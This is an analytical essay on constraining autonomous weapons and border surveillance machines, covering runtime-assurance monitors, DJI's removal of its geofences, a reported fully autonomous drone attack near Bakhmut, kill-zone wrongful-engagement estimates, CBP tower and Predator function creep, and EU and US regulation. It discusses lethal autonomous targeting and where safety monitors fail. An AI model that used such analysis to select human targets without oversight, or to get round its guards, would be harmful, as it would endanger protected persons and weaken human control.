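A guard needs a rule for when its position sources disagree. Cutting the power is cautious and suits a test range, but in a war it would let an enemy bring down every guarded drone within reach of a jammer, so commanders would have a strong reason to switch the guard off. A gentler rule would lock the weapon first and let the drone fly home on inertial sensors while its position error is still small. The army would lose the attack but not the aircraft. A hardware limit such as battery capacity can back up this rule, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second with ten minutes of battery left cannot travel more than 12 kilometres in still air, whatever its receiver reports.

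### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. A complex controller operates the machine while a simple monitor checks the result. Before the machine breaks a limit, the monitor takes over or hands control to a simple backup. Engineers then need to prove that the monitor will detect the problem in time and that the backup is safe, but not that the complex controller will always stay within its limits.

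Young and colleagues call the method by an older name, the simplex architecture, and describe Safeguard as a very simple system that constrains an autopilot which would be harder and more expensive to certify. The method is especially attractive for controllers that learn from data, because testing cannot cover everything they might do. When NASA was developing Safeguard, the standards body ASTM International was already drafting a practice for drones with "adaptive algorithms". That practice became standard F3269, which ASTM extended in 2021 from drones to aircraft systems in general. NASA has since run more than 100 flight experiments with onboard systems that monitor several hazards at once. At first these systems only recorded the manoeuvres they would have commanded, but later they steered the aircraft.

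A monitor can enforce limits on speed, height, elapsed time and the number of shots as well as position, because a small program can compare each of these with a limit. In the bound on wrongful engagements, such a monitor can hold T and N to what the designers intended, and can keep r down by keeping the machine away from places with more people. It does not reduce q, the chance that the machine wrongly engages someone within reach.

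### Why a guard cannot check who is a combatant

Runtime assurance suits position limits because a machine's position can be measured independently of the machine. Engineers can survey a line on the ground, fly a drone across it repeatedly and compare every signal with the drone's true position. The drone also approaches the line gradually, so the runtime monitor can detect a likely crossing before it happens.

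Whether a person is a combatant can depend on what a gesture means, as when a soldier raises both hands. A monitor would have to interpret such signals, which would make it about as complex as the targeting software it checks and no easier to verify. It would also be hard to test, because investigators sometimes cannot establish whether a dead person was a fighter even after months of work.

There is no counterpart to the 80 metres either, since no instrument measures how close a soldier is to surrendering.

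Instead of relying on a simple monitor, a weapon could require two targeting programs built by separate teams to agree before it fired. This would be a useful extra filter, but nobody could verify it as they can verify a boundary. If each program wrongly engaged 2 per cent of protected persons and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly engage the same person only 0.04 per cent of the time. Their errors are unlikely to be unrelated, however, since both programs would see the same blurred figure with something long in his hands. If the second program repeated half of the first one's errors, the combined rate would be 1 per cent.

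A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. Holding fire is safe enough for a border gun on a quiet night, so a guard could block firing whenever the sensor readings are unclear. But if a missile is 17 seconds from a warship, holding fire may get the crew killed. A guard can stop an air defence system from firing into an airliner's corridor or above a set height, but it cannot determine whether an object in the permitted zone is a missile.

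All of this concerns how well a guard works while it is switched on. Whether outsiders could check that an army's guard is genuine is a separate question, which comes up again in the United Nations talks.

### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had clear rules for consumer drones. The system could stop a drone from taking off near airports, prisons and government buildings, and an operator with a good reason to fly there had to ask DJI to lift the restriction. DJI (2025) describes the system as a voluntary safety feature. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) reports that the US FAA does not require manufacturers to provide geofencing.

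DJI began replacing the blocks with warnings in Europe in January 2024 and did the same in the United States a year later. In November 2025, it announced that its remaining no-fly zones elsewhere would also become "Enhanced Warning Zones" and that it would close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). A pilot in one of these zones sees an alert and decides whether to continue.

DJI had reasonable grounds for its geofencing update, because its maps did not always match the law and it blocked some flights that the authorities allowed. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that commercial pilots and emergency crews with official clearance still had to wait hours or days for an unlock code. The Polish site benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that DJI drones with an official European class mark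 have used only the national authorities' maps since January 2026. Drones now also broadcast an identity signal, which makes it easier to find and punish a pilot who breaks the rules.

However, punishment comes only after a flight that a block could have prevented. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports criticism from DJI's former head of policy and mentions that a drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. According to DroneDJ, the pilot went to prison for 14 days and had to pay $156,000. The collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's US policy change, so the new policy cannot have caused it. If anything, the collision shows that the old geofence had gaps.

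DJI now says that the system was always meant to educate pilots and never to enforce the rules, although it had stopped some drones from taking off. No law required the company to keep these blocks, so it was free to remove them. It did not have to recall any drones, because American users could install the change by connecting their flight app to the internet and pressing "Update".

An independent guard would not have prevented this. Safeguard stops a faulty autopilot from flying the aircraft across the boundary, but it reads that boundary from a file, StayInZone.txt, which the operator loads before take-off.

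## Armed drones confined to a search area in Ukraine

An operator can also load a boundary into an armed drone, which can then search for targets inside that area and attack them on its own. Soldiers often call such an area a kill box. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that Ukrainian troops had tried this on Russian soldiers two years earlier. If he is right, this is the clearest known case of drones killing people whom no human had picked out.

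### The test near Bakhmut

Kokhanovskyy, who runs the company Aero Center, spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published its article on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the title as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

The test used ten quadcopters. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched a set area and attacked what it found. The operators had no video and could not call the drones back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted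 drones later inspected the area, and he described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the test. A Ukrainian unit ran it, according to the news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the government has not confirmed it, and the broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) reports that nobody has published footage or other proof. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and, according to another Small Wars Journal article, wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy.

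The evidence for the deaths comes from the inspection flight and is weak. A pilot who sees bodies on contested ground cannot tell what killed them or when, because shells and piloted drones kill people in the same fields. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) nevertheless calls the deaths confirmed. Even if the drones killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck, as few as three of the ten drones could have done so. The others may have crashed, run out of power, or hit the same targets again, and without a link the operators could not have known what happened to them.

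Kokhanovskyy's story is still plausible. Ukrainian drones can already hold their course under jamming and finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. Craig S. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the remaining step was more a decision about doctrine than an engineering breakthrough. The modest result also makes the story slightly more credible, since someone inventing a success might have claimed more than a truck and two men.

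Earlier claims of autonomous attacks were also hard to prove. A United Nations report suggested that a drone might have attacked militia fighters on its own in Libya in 2020, but Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) notes that it is hard to rule out human involvement. According to dev.ua, reports in 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets on their own concerned vehicles, not infantry.

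### Where the drones could kill, and whom

The search area limited where the drones could kill, and their batteries limited how long they could search. If each drone destroyed itself when it attacked, ten drones could make at most ten attacks. But Kokhanovskyy described nothing that protected anyone inside the area. According to Smith, the human no longer decided whether to attack a particular person and only authorised the drones to attack anything they identified inside the area.

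A small search area therefore lowers one term in the bound on wrongful engagements, r, the rate at which protected persons come within reach, but leaves q, the chance of wrongly engaging each of them, close to 1. This assumes that the drones stayed inside the area, but the published accounts describe no safeguard to keep them there, and jamming can cause errors in a drone's estimate of its position.

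The accounts also do not give the size of the area, which greatly affects how many protected persons the drones could attack. The table compares a crossroads, including the ground within 100 metres of it, with an area of 20 square miles, assuming that there are two protected persons per square kilometre, spread evenly, and that the drones attack everyone they see.

| | Crossroads | 20 square miles |
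|---|---|---|
| Area in square kilometres | 0.03 | 52 |
| Protected persons present | 0.06 | 104 |
| Bound on wrongful engagements, 10 drones | 0.06 | 10 |
| Bound on wrongful engagements, 200 drones | 0.06 | 104 |

The larger area contains about 1,650 times as many protected persons. With ten drones, the bound stops rising at 5 square kilometres, where there are as many protected persons as drones. Enlarging the area further puts more people at risk without raising the bound. Ten drones could not search all 52 square kilometres. If each flew at 8 metres a second for twenty minutes and saw a strip 100 metres wide, together they would cover about 10 square kilometres. Two hundred drones could search the whole area, so limiting the number of drones is useful only if the limit is kept low.

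In practice, people gather in cellars and along roads rather than spreading out evenly, and a crossroads attracts the traffic that a commander would most want to spare. If one ambulance passed every hour and the drones watched for twenty minutes, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be about 0.33, five times the figure in the table. Another advantage of a crossroads is that a piloted drone can watch it until the moment of launch, which is not possible for an area of 52 square kilometres.

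### Why a radar is a safer target than a person

The Harpy, the Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar, also searches an area on its own. It can search for far longer than a quadcopter, but it poses less danger to most people below because its target profile is limited to radar signals, which someone carrying a stretcher or hiding in a cellar does not emit. Of the 104 protected persons in the table's 20 square miles, a Harpy would endanger only those near a radar that matched its settings.

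A radar crew can also stop being a target by switching off the radar, because the Harpy's sensor detects that the signal has gone. The Harpy's limit on target type works because a measurable signal distinguishes targets from non-targets. A wounded soldier has no such signal to switch off, since his body keeps its shape and heat.

However, choosing objects as targets does not protect the people beside them. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station, where its software apparently selected the propane tanks. Investigators recovered a small computer from the wreckage. The news site Irtafax (2026) reports that specialists found none of the usual equipment for communicating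 with an operator, although Reuters could not independently verify reports that Russia was using fully autonomous drones.

The physical evidence is better than for the Bakhmut test, since investigators had parts of the drone to examine. The search area was probably very small, but a small area protects civilians only if few of them are there. This one was a petrol station in a city, so people were bound to be near any target the software chose.

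### What Ukraine forbids

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Kokhanovskyy says his project went no further because of this rule. It is unclear whether the rule already applied in 2024 or whether the unit had permission to depart from it.

Sources describe the ban differently. Small Wars Journal says it bans using AI in the final stage of an interception, which would be surprisingly broad. In September 2026 the ministry announced tests of drones that steer themselves onto moving ground targets. Holovne v Ukraini reports that six of the seven makers passed and that the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. Software is evidently allowed to steer the drone once a target is chosen, so the ban must concern who chooses the target.

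The ministry says that algorithms are now trusted with tasks up to "autonomous" engagement, while the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026), drawing on Business Insider, reports that an operator still makes the final choice of target. These can both be true if the ministry means that a drone completes an attack on a target someone has already chosen. The ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use in August 2026 and wants such technology on every front-line drone.

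Soldiers who spoke publicly say they keep to the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. His statement covers only his regiment and does not show what other units do when their links fail.

The rule may not last. According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax it, but Tom's Hardware attributes the statement to other officials at the press event. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, was enthusiastic about autonomy. In Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile, he calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", though his aides said the technology mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. Some commanders thought his plans for robot warfare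 had little to do with conditions in the trenches.

President Zelensky dismissed Defence Minister Fedorov in July, and in September Fedorov launched a private initiative to replace soldiers with robots, according to *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026). His successor, Yevhen Khmara, has discussed weapons for 2027 with the commander-in-chief. *Ukraine Has Set Priorities for the Armed Forces' Armaments for 2027* (UA.News) lists the main tasks as increasing domestic production, improving existing weapons and extending the range of strikes, which give little sign of Khmara's views on autonomy. 24 Kanal reported in late September that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, had warned of losing control over military AI.

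### A zone with no fixed depth

Ukraine also wants drones and robots to operate continuously in a zone along the front, with a planned depth of 15 to 20 kilometres, according to CNN. People often call this strip the "kill zone", which makes it easy to confuse with a search area. People now pilot most of the drones in the zone and choose most of the targets, whereas in a search area the software chooses them. A commander who wanted to send out autonomous drones would probably start in the kill zone.

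Figures for the kill zone's depth vary by speaker and date. An earlier defence minister spoke of 10, 15 or even 30 kilometres, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine plans 30-kilometer Kill Zone to trap Russian forces* (2025). About a month later, the commander-in-chief put it at up to 10 kilometres, as Espreso's *Ukraine’s top commander* (2025) reports. Fedorov gave a figure of up to 15 kilometres for the project that coordinates the best drone units, in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Drone Line units strike every fourth enemy target* (2026). Valerii Zaluzhny, a former commander-in-chief, describes a "robotic kill zone" 30 kilometres deep in Harding (2026), *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'*.

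These figures describe how far drones can reach or how far officials want them to reach. None of them limits the drones the way a fence limits a minefield, and a longer-range drone expands the area without anyone deciding whether the added ground is empty. DroneXL (2026), citing The Telegraph, puts the boundary for Ukraine's deeper strikes at 150 kilometres, ten times the earlier depth of the zone. Occupied cities such as Donetsk are well within that distance.

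Even the planned zone is very large. For every 100 kilometres of front, a strip 15 to 20 kilometres deep covers 1,500 to 2,000 square kilometres, about thirty to forty times the larger area in the table. If one protected person remained in every 20 square kilometres, there would be 75 to 100 of them in that strip. An army that treated the whole strip as one search area would lose most of the benefit of limiting where its drones can operate.

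### The argument for search areas

Supporters of search areas can point out that most civilians have fled the ground nearest the front. Zaluzhny says few people are there, and Fedorov expects the zone to empty completely as machines take over the fighting. With few civilians present, r would be low enough to make up for a crude target profile. In the table's larger area, cutting the density from two protected persons per square kilometre to one per hundred square kilometres would reduce the number present from 104 to about 0.5.

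A more practical reason is jamming, which can make a piloted drone useless by cutting its link, while a drone with a search area can carry on. Losses among pilots are another reason. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should. It also argues that human approval can become a formality when there are more targets than anyone can review. A search area should be compared with the human control that tired pilots actually provide, which may be much less than the rules require.

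A human commander still chooses the place, the time and the number of drones, much as an artillery officer chooses where shells will land. With artillery, too, there is no check on who is at the target when a shell lands. Ukrainian commanders have a further reason to choose carefully because, as Smith notes, the civilians killed by mistake are mostly Ukrainian.

Jamming is a weaker argument for these drones than it looks, because Ukraine already has another way to deal with it. With what pilots call target lock, a person picks the target on the drone's camera, and the software completes the attack if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, calls the function very useful and says that systems on the battlefield still keep a human largely in the loop. Target lock lets a person choose the individual target even though pilots often lose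 the signal in the last part of the flight.

It does not help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen anything, or if nobody yet knows where the enemy is. Search areas would be most justified in those cases, but that is also when the commander knows least about who is there.

The comparison with artillery has a similar weakness. A shell lands where someone aimed it, usually within a minute or so, whereas a drone may search for twenty minutes and attack someone who was not in the area when the commander approved it. The difference is smaller if the area is a crossroads and the drones have only a few minutes of battery left, so the comparison supports brief searches of small areas much better than long searches of large ones.

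### Who remains in an empty zone

An evacuated zone still contains protected persons, including medics, evacuees passing through and residents who refuse to leave. No reliable count of those residents is available for the drone zone. Militarnyi's *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare* describes the zone as a place of higher risk rather than certain death, and says infantry can stay in position there for months. Some of them will be wounded or try to surrender, and they too are protected.

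Human rights lawyers object to treating everyone in a zone as an enemy, as they did with the sentry guns. The objection is weaker in open war when the targets are soldiers who are fighting, because the law allows an army to kill them. But it still applies to attacks on medics and anyone who has stopped fighting, and the drones in Kokhanovskyy's account had no way to avoid attacking them.

The wounded may be the largest of these groups, because drones also make it dangerous to fetch them. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian casualties now wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation instead of the traditional "golden hour". Waits on the Russian side may differ, but its rescuers also have to move under drones. Suppose that five soldiers a day are wounded in a search area and stop fighting. If rescuers evacuated each within an hour, the area would contain about 0.2 wounded soldiers on average. With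 waits of 24 to 72 hours, it would contain 5 to 15. Drones therefore drive civilians out of a zone but also leave more wounded soldiers in it, whom nobody may attack.

A pilot with a working video link can see a soldier drop his rifle or drag an injured leg, though the pilot may ignore this. Once one of these drones loses the link, nobody can accept a soldier's surrender as it approaches.

Ukraine also measures success by enemy deaths. ArmyInform's *Strengthening Defense Alongside Diplomacy* (2026) sets out the war plan that Fedorov presented as minister, which aimed to kill more than 200 Russian soldiers for each square kilometre of ground. A commander judged by that figure gets no credit for sparing someone. If nobody films the attack, a wounded man may also be counted as dead after an inspection flight.

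### What evidence would decide between them

Much of the disagreement is about who is in the area. If drones attack everyone they see, the share of attacks on people that are wrongful will roughly equal the share of people there who are protected. With 200 fit soldiers and the 5 to 15 wounded from the example, that would be 2 to 7 per cent, before counting any medics or residents. An army could estimate the real figure by flying reconnaissance drones over a proposed area at different hours and having analysts classify everyone they saw. Local officials and aid groups could help count residents, many of whom would be indoors.

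Software meant to spare some people needs a different test. Unarmed drones could fly over the same ground and record whom they would have attacked. Reviewers could compare those choices with those of pilots flying with ordinary links and with target lock. This would be fair to both sides, since pilots make mistakes too.

Such a test needs many encounters with protected persons. Even if the software wrongly selected none of 300 such persons, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate would be about 1 per cent. Collecting that many encounters in a nearly empty area would take a long time. Testers would have to stage some of them, with people acting as medics and as wounded or surrendering soldiers. The software may recognise actors on a training ground more easily than frightened men in a ruined trench.

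Evidence from real attacks would matter most, but Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no video or operator logs. An army could send a second drone to film each attack, or have the attacking drone store its last images in a part likely to survive. For the Bakhmut test, even footage from before and after would help show whether the men were alive when the drones arrived and whether they were still fighting.

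Search areas would be easier to justify if surveys found almost no protected persons in them and the drones made no more wrongful attacks than pilots using target lock. If the wounded made up several per cent of the people present, attacking everyone would be unjustified even if every civilian had left. The army would then have to restrict the drones to attacking vehicles or other equipment, or keep a person choosing each target.

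## Border surveillance machines used for other tasks in the United States and Europe

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has hundreds of unarmed towers that watch for people and vehicles so that agents can respond. Because the towers cannot shoot anyone, N is zero in the bound on wrongful engagements, and the bound is therefore zero. But the bound counts only uses of force, not what a government can do with the pictures. Changing a rule about whom the cameras may watch is also much easier than arming a tower.

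### What the towers detect and where they stand

The autonomous towers search with radar, thermal cameras and ordinary cameras, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Their software picks out a person or vehicle and follows it. Anduril, the defence company that makes many of the towers, says its 80-foot extended-range model can detect, classify and track objects more than five miles away, Unmanned Airspace reports. With a clear view in every direction, a tower with a five-mile range covers about 78 square miles.

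The towers send their data to Border Patrol command centres, where agents decide whether to go out and stop someone. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit of the Canadian border, describes specialists whose job includes watching the video feeds, and whom the agency has trouble hiring. Government Executive (2026) quotes the auditors' finding that the Border Patrol lacks the people to monitor all its surveillance equipment on that border. This shortage is one reason to automate the monitoring. CBP told The San Diego Union-Tribune that the towers free agents for enforcement and humanitarian work.

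Nobody outside US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) seems to have an exact count of its surveillance towers. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* gives two figures for towers in the field, 803 and 830, which include older types that are not autonomous. A San Diego newspaper reports that EFF researchers have found at least 585 autonomous towers along the Mexican border. CBP plans to have about 2,300 towers by March 2034, all with autonomous functions. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* says that more than 200 long-range towers are on order for the border with Mexico. Fortune (2026) reports that towers and ground sensors will cover roughly 535 miles of that border without a wall.

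The lack of a weapon is a firm hardware limit, but the limit on where the towers can be used is weaker. *US Border Patrol deploys autonomous surveillance towers*, a Border Patrol announcement reprinted by Caribbean News Global, advertises them as mobile and quick to relocate. In April 2026, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026), CBP asked the Californian city of San Clemente for permission to put one on a ridge 1.5 miles inland. The agency said the tower would watch for activity offshore, but most of the city lies below the ridge. A metal stop could keep the camera from turning towards some neighbourhoods, and software could block others from view, but whoever controls the software could undo that.

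San Clemente at least had a say before the tower went up, because CBP needed its permission. Other checks on the programme deal with different questions. CBP's commissioner told FedScoop that outside validators and agents help test the towers. Those tests can show that a tower detects people, but not why someone is watching them. The programme has run since 2022 without an approved baseline for cost and schedule. GAO reports that officials want a baseline that fixes the total number of towers and the completion date but lets them adjust the types and deployments as needs change. That flexibility would make sense for a border where smuggling routes move, but it would also give people outside the programme fewer occasions to ask why a tower is going to a new place.

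### Drones over Minneapolis and Los Angeles

CBP has flown its unarmed Predator drones well beyond the border. On 29 May 2020, four days after a police officer killed George Floyd, one flew over the protests in Minneapolis. WRAL's *Customs and Border Protection drone flew over Minneapolis to provide live video* reports that the drone was there to send pictures to law enforcement and returned to North Dakota when CBP learned that nobody needed it. The flight lasted 90 minutes and mostly filmed clouds, according to Privacy International's *US CBP releases aerial surveillance video of Minneapolis protests*.

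The drone's location and task had both changed, and CBP could make such changes itself by agreeing to help another agency. EPIC, a privacy group, quotes CBP as saying that it routinely gives such help away from the border. The published accounts mention no outside approval. The checks came after the flight. Democrats on a House committee asked for documents, according to Government Technology's *Predator Drone over Minneapolis Stokes Surveillance Fears*, and a records request produced the video. POGO, a watchdog group, says that CBP had earlier used a Predator over protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017.

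Predators next flew over demonstrators on the weekend of 7 June 2025, when thousands of people in Los Angeles were protesting against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* reports that the flights continued for at least four more days. American officials told the outlet that government policy had been to keep the drones away from demonstrations, to avoid appearing to spy on people exercising their constitutional rights. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, could depart from this policy without a legislature repealing it.

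A CBP spokesman told TWZ that the drones were supporting ICE and protecting officers, and that the agency was not engaged in "the surveillance of First Amendment activities", which include speech and peaceful assembly. On 10 June, however, DHS posted what it called drone footage of rioters, though palabra could not establish whether a Predator had taken it. CBP may have described its purpose accurately, but a camera used to protect officers in a crowd also films the crowd, whatever the operator's purpose. A letter published by Senator Markey's office warns that DHS could later run face recognition on such images.

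By then, CBP routinely lent its drones to other agencies. The flight logs described in 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year* cover March 2024 to March 2025, so most of those flights took place under the Biden administration. Fewer people have crossed the border since, and Adam Isacson of the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, told palabra that this leaves drones free for use elsewhere. Expensive, idle machines are obvious candidates for function creep because lending them costs their owners almost nothing.

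### Border land becomes military land

In April 2025 the government left the machines where they were and changed the status of the land. According to a Texas Tribune (2026) investigation with ProPublica, President Trump had federal agencies transfer more than 200 miles of borderland in Texas and New Mexico to the armed forces. The land became an extension of existing Army bases, called a national defense area. Federal law generally bars the military from detaining civilians inside the United States, but troops may catch intruders on their own bases. Anyone who crossed the border there could be charged with trespassing on military property.

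By July 2026 there were five such areas, and the government had announced a sixth, according to GAO's *Southern Border Security* (2026). By the end of March, the Pentagon had committed $387 million to them for signs, fences, buoys, patrols and surveillance technology. The same riverbank camera could therefore be used for police work one week and to guard a military base the next.

The courts were the main check. At least 4,700 people faced the trespass charges in the first year, and prosecutors dropped or judges dismissed about 60 per cent of the cases. At least nine judges found legal faults in the cases, mostly because defendants had not known they were on military land. The US attorney for New Mexico said there were at least 199 warning signs. Chief Magistrate Judge Gregory Wormuth replied, in a ruling quoted by News and Sentinel (2025), that the existence of some signs did not show that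 a defendant "could have seen, let alone did see" them. In most of the 1,300 New Mexico records that gave a distance, the defendant was more than 1,000 feet from any sign.

The signs around minefields and sentry guns had the same weakness, but here a judge could examine it before the government imposed the penalty, though this check was slow and partial. Jose Omar Flores-Penaloza, who was willing to plead guilty to illegal entry, spent 40 days in custody before Wormuth acquitted him of trespassing for lack of evidence that he had entered the zone. Many defendants in Texas pleaded guilty because fighting the charge meant waiting in jail. Some judges did convict, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported one such verdict by an El Paso judge that June. When New Mexico judges threw out charges for lack of probable cause, prosecutors revived more than 1,600 of them with a different kind of charging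 document.

The judges were ruling on charges against individuals, so the zones remained in place and grew. The Justice Department says the prosecutions deter illegal crossings and cartels, but gave the reporters no documents to support this. About 1,500 troops had made 68 apprehensions by March 2026. The low count could mean that deterrence works, or that the Border Patrol was already catching nearly everyone.

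### Laser shots over Texas

In early February 2026, CBP staff fired a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss, the Army base beside El Paso. Aerospace News, citing other outlets, reports that the laser was a 20-kilowatt LOCUST on loan from the Pentagon, and that a military task force had trained the CBP staff. The Pentagon had previously tried such lasers in more remote places. At 11.30 p.m. on 10 February the FAA, the American aviation regulator, closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours.

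Officials gave incompatible accounts of what the laser had hit. The government said that cartel drones had crossed the border and "the threat has been neutralized" (quoted in Quesada, *Pentagon Uses Anti-Drone Laser Amid Airspace Closure*, 2026). An official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone. A source told ABC News the object was a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the shot had hit no target (*US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, 2026).

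They also disagreed about why the FAA had acted. The administration blamed the drones. In *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*, Lee and Boak (2026) traced the closure to the Pentagon's plans to test the laser. In *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) reported that CBP had already used it with the Pentagon's permission. According to DW, the FAA and the Pentagon were due to discuss the danger to aircraft on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without waiting. Most of these sources were anonymous, but several agree that one part of the government used the weapon before another had finished checking whether it was safe. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that poor communication had caused the trouble.

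The loan had given a border agency a weapon and brought that weapon close to a city of nearly 700,000 people. The Pentagon could make both changes. The FAA had separate legal powers but could not switch off the laser. It could only clear the airspace, which kept aircraft out of the laser's reach but stranded passengers.

Later that month the military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone. In a joint statement, the FAA, CBP and the Pentagon called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it had been in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial flights. The military must notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone, but that requirement could not protect the drone itself. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting airliners, and members of Congress called for an independent investigation. No report indicates that either laser chose its own target. The mistake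 resembles those of the Patriot crews, who also shot down aircraft from their own side.

### Regulating how border robots are used

An unarmed robot can be armed after an agency buys it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* notes that CBP was testing robot dogs from a company that was also working with another firm to mount weapons on its robots. Most makers of legged robots forbid customers to use them to harm or intimidate people, but cannot enforce this. A maker can also drop its own restrictions, as DJI did with its no-fly zones. The Federation therefore wants rules on what an agency may do with a robot after buying it.

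The proposal would add a chapter to CBP's use-of-force policy covering any mobile surveillance machine, whether or not a person steers it. Such a machine could never use force, stop a vehicle, arrest anyone or threaten to do so. It would have to stay at least two feet from people, but could drop water or medical supplies from that distance or connect someone with an officer by video. A committee including migrant rights groups and border residents would review related new technology before CBP adopted it. The Federation considers the Defense Department's existing directive on autonomous weapons unsuitable because it assumes a battlefield with enemy combatants, while a border patrol mostly meets civilians.

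The ban on force is clear enough for a guard to enforce, since a machine can be built without the parts it would need to fire or spray. The two-foot rule requires a machine to start braking while it is still more than two feet from a person. By the stopping formula for drones, a robot dog that walks at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels almost 0.6 metres before it halts, so it must start braking about 1.2 metres from a person who is standing still. With the same reaction time and braking, a quadcopter at 5 metres a second would have to start at 4.7 metres, before any allowance for sensor error.

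However, watching people would remain lawful. A Predator fits the definition of a mobile sentry device, but flying one over a protest wouldn't break the rules unless someone could show that the flight was meant to intimidate. The rules would also be part of CBP's own policy, which the agency could rewrite. The Federation chose this route because CBP could act immediately. It mentions a separate directive, drafted by a wider committee, as a slower alternative.

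### Roborder and the question of later misuse

In Europe, a similar argument began before the machines were ready. In 2017 the European Union gave about €8 million to Roborder, a project to develop swarms of drones, boats and ground vehicles that would patrol borders together. According to The Intercept, the machines would locate people partly by their mobile phone signals, recognise humans, guns and vehicles, and alert a border guard. The project's technical manager said the robots would have no authority to act against anyone.

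The grant required the developers to consider whether someone could misuse their work. They answered that these concerns did not apply, because they only meant to develop and test the technology and would not sell or transfer it outside the EU during the project. In interviews, they acknowledged that companies might sell it elsewhere once the project ended. The technical manager said that adding face recognition would be technically possible. A spokesperson for the funding programme said it could not control how or where anyone eventually used the results.

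Even if the developers' answer was accurate for the years of the grant, it did not address the greater risk of misuse once somebody turns the prototype into a product. They also contradicted themselves in their paperwork, first denying that the project had any potential for both civil and military use, then saying ten pages later that it involved items with that potential. Their ethics adviser tried to reconcile the two statements by finding "some dual-use potential but no dual-use activity". The developers could have described the most likely changes, such as adding face recognition or a weapon, and said who would have to approve each one, even though researchers can reasonably object that they cannot foresee every buyer and that cameras and quadcopters are common goods.

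### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to this by basing duties on a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that detects, recognises or identifies people for border control, except to check travel documents. It also includes tools that assess the risk a traveller poses or help officials examine asylum and visa applications. A swarm like Roborder's would probably count as high-risk if a border force put it into service.

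Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. A public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The Act also covers function creep, because an organisation that makes an existing system high-risk by giving it a new purpose takes on the maker's legal duties.

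These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as border control and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

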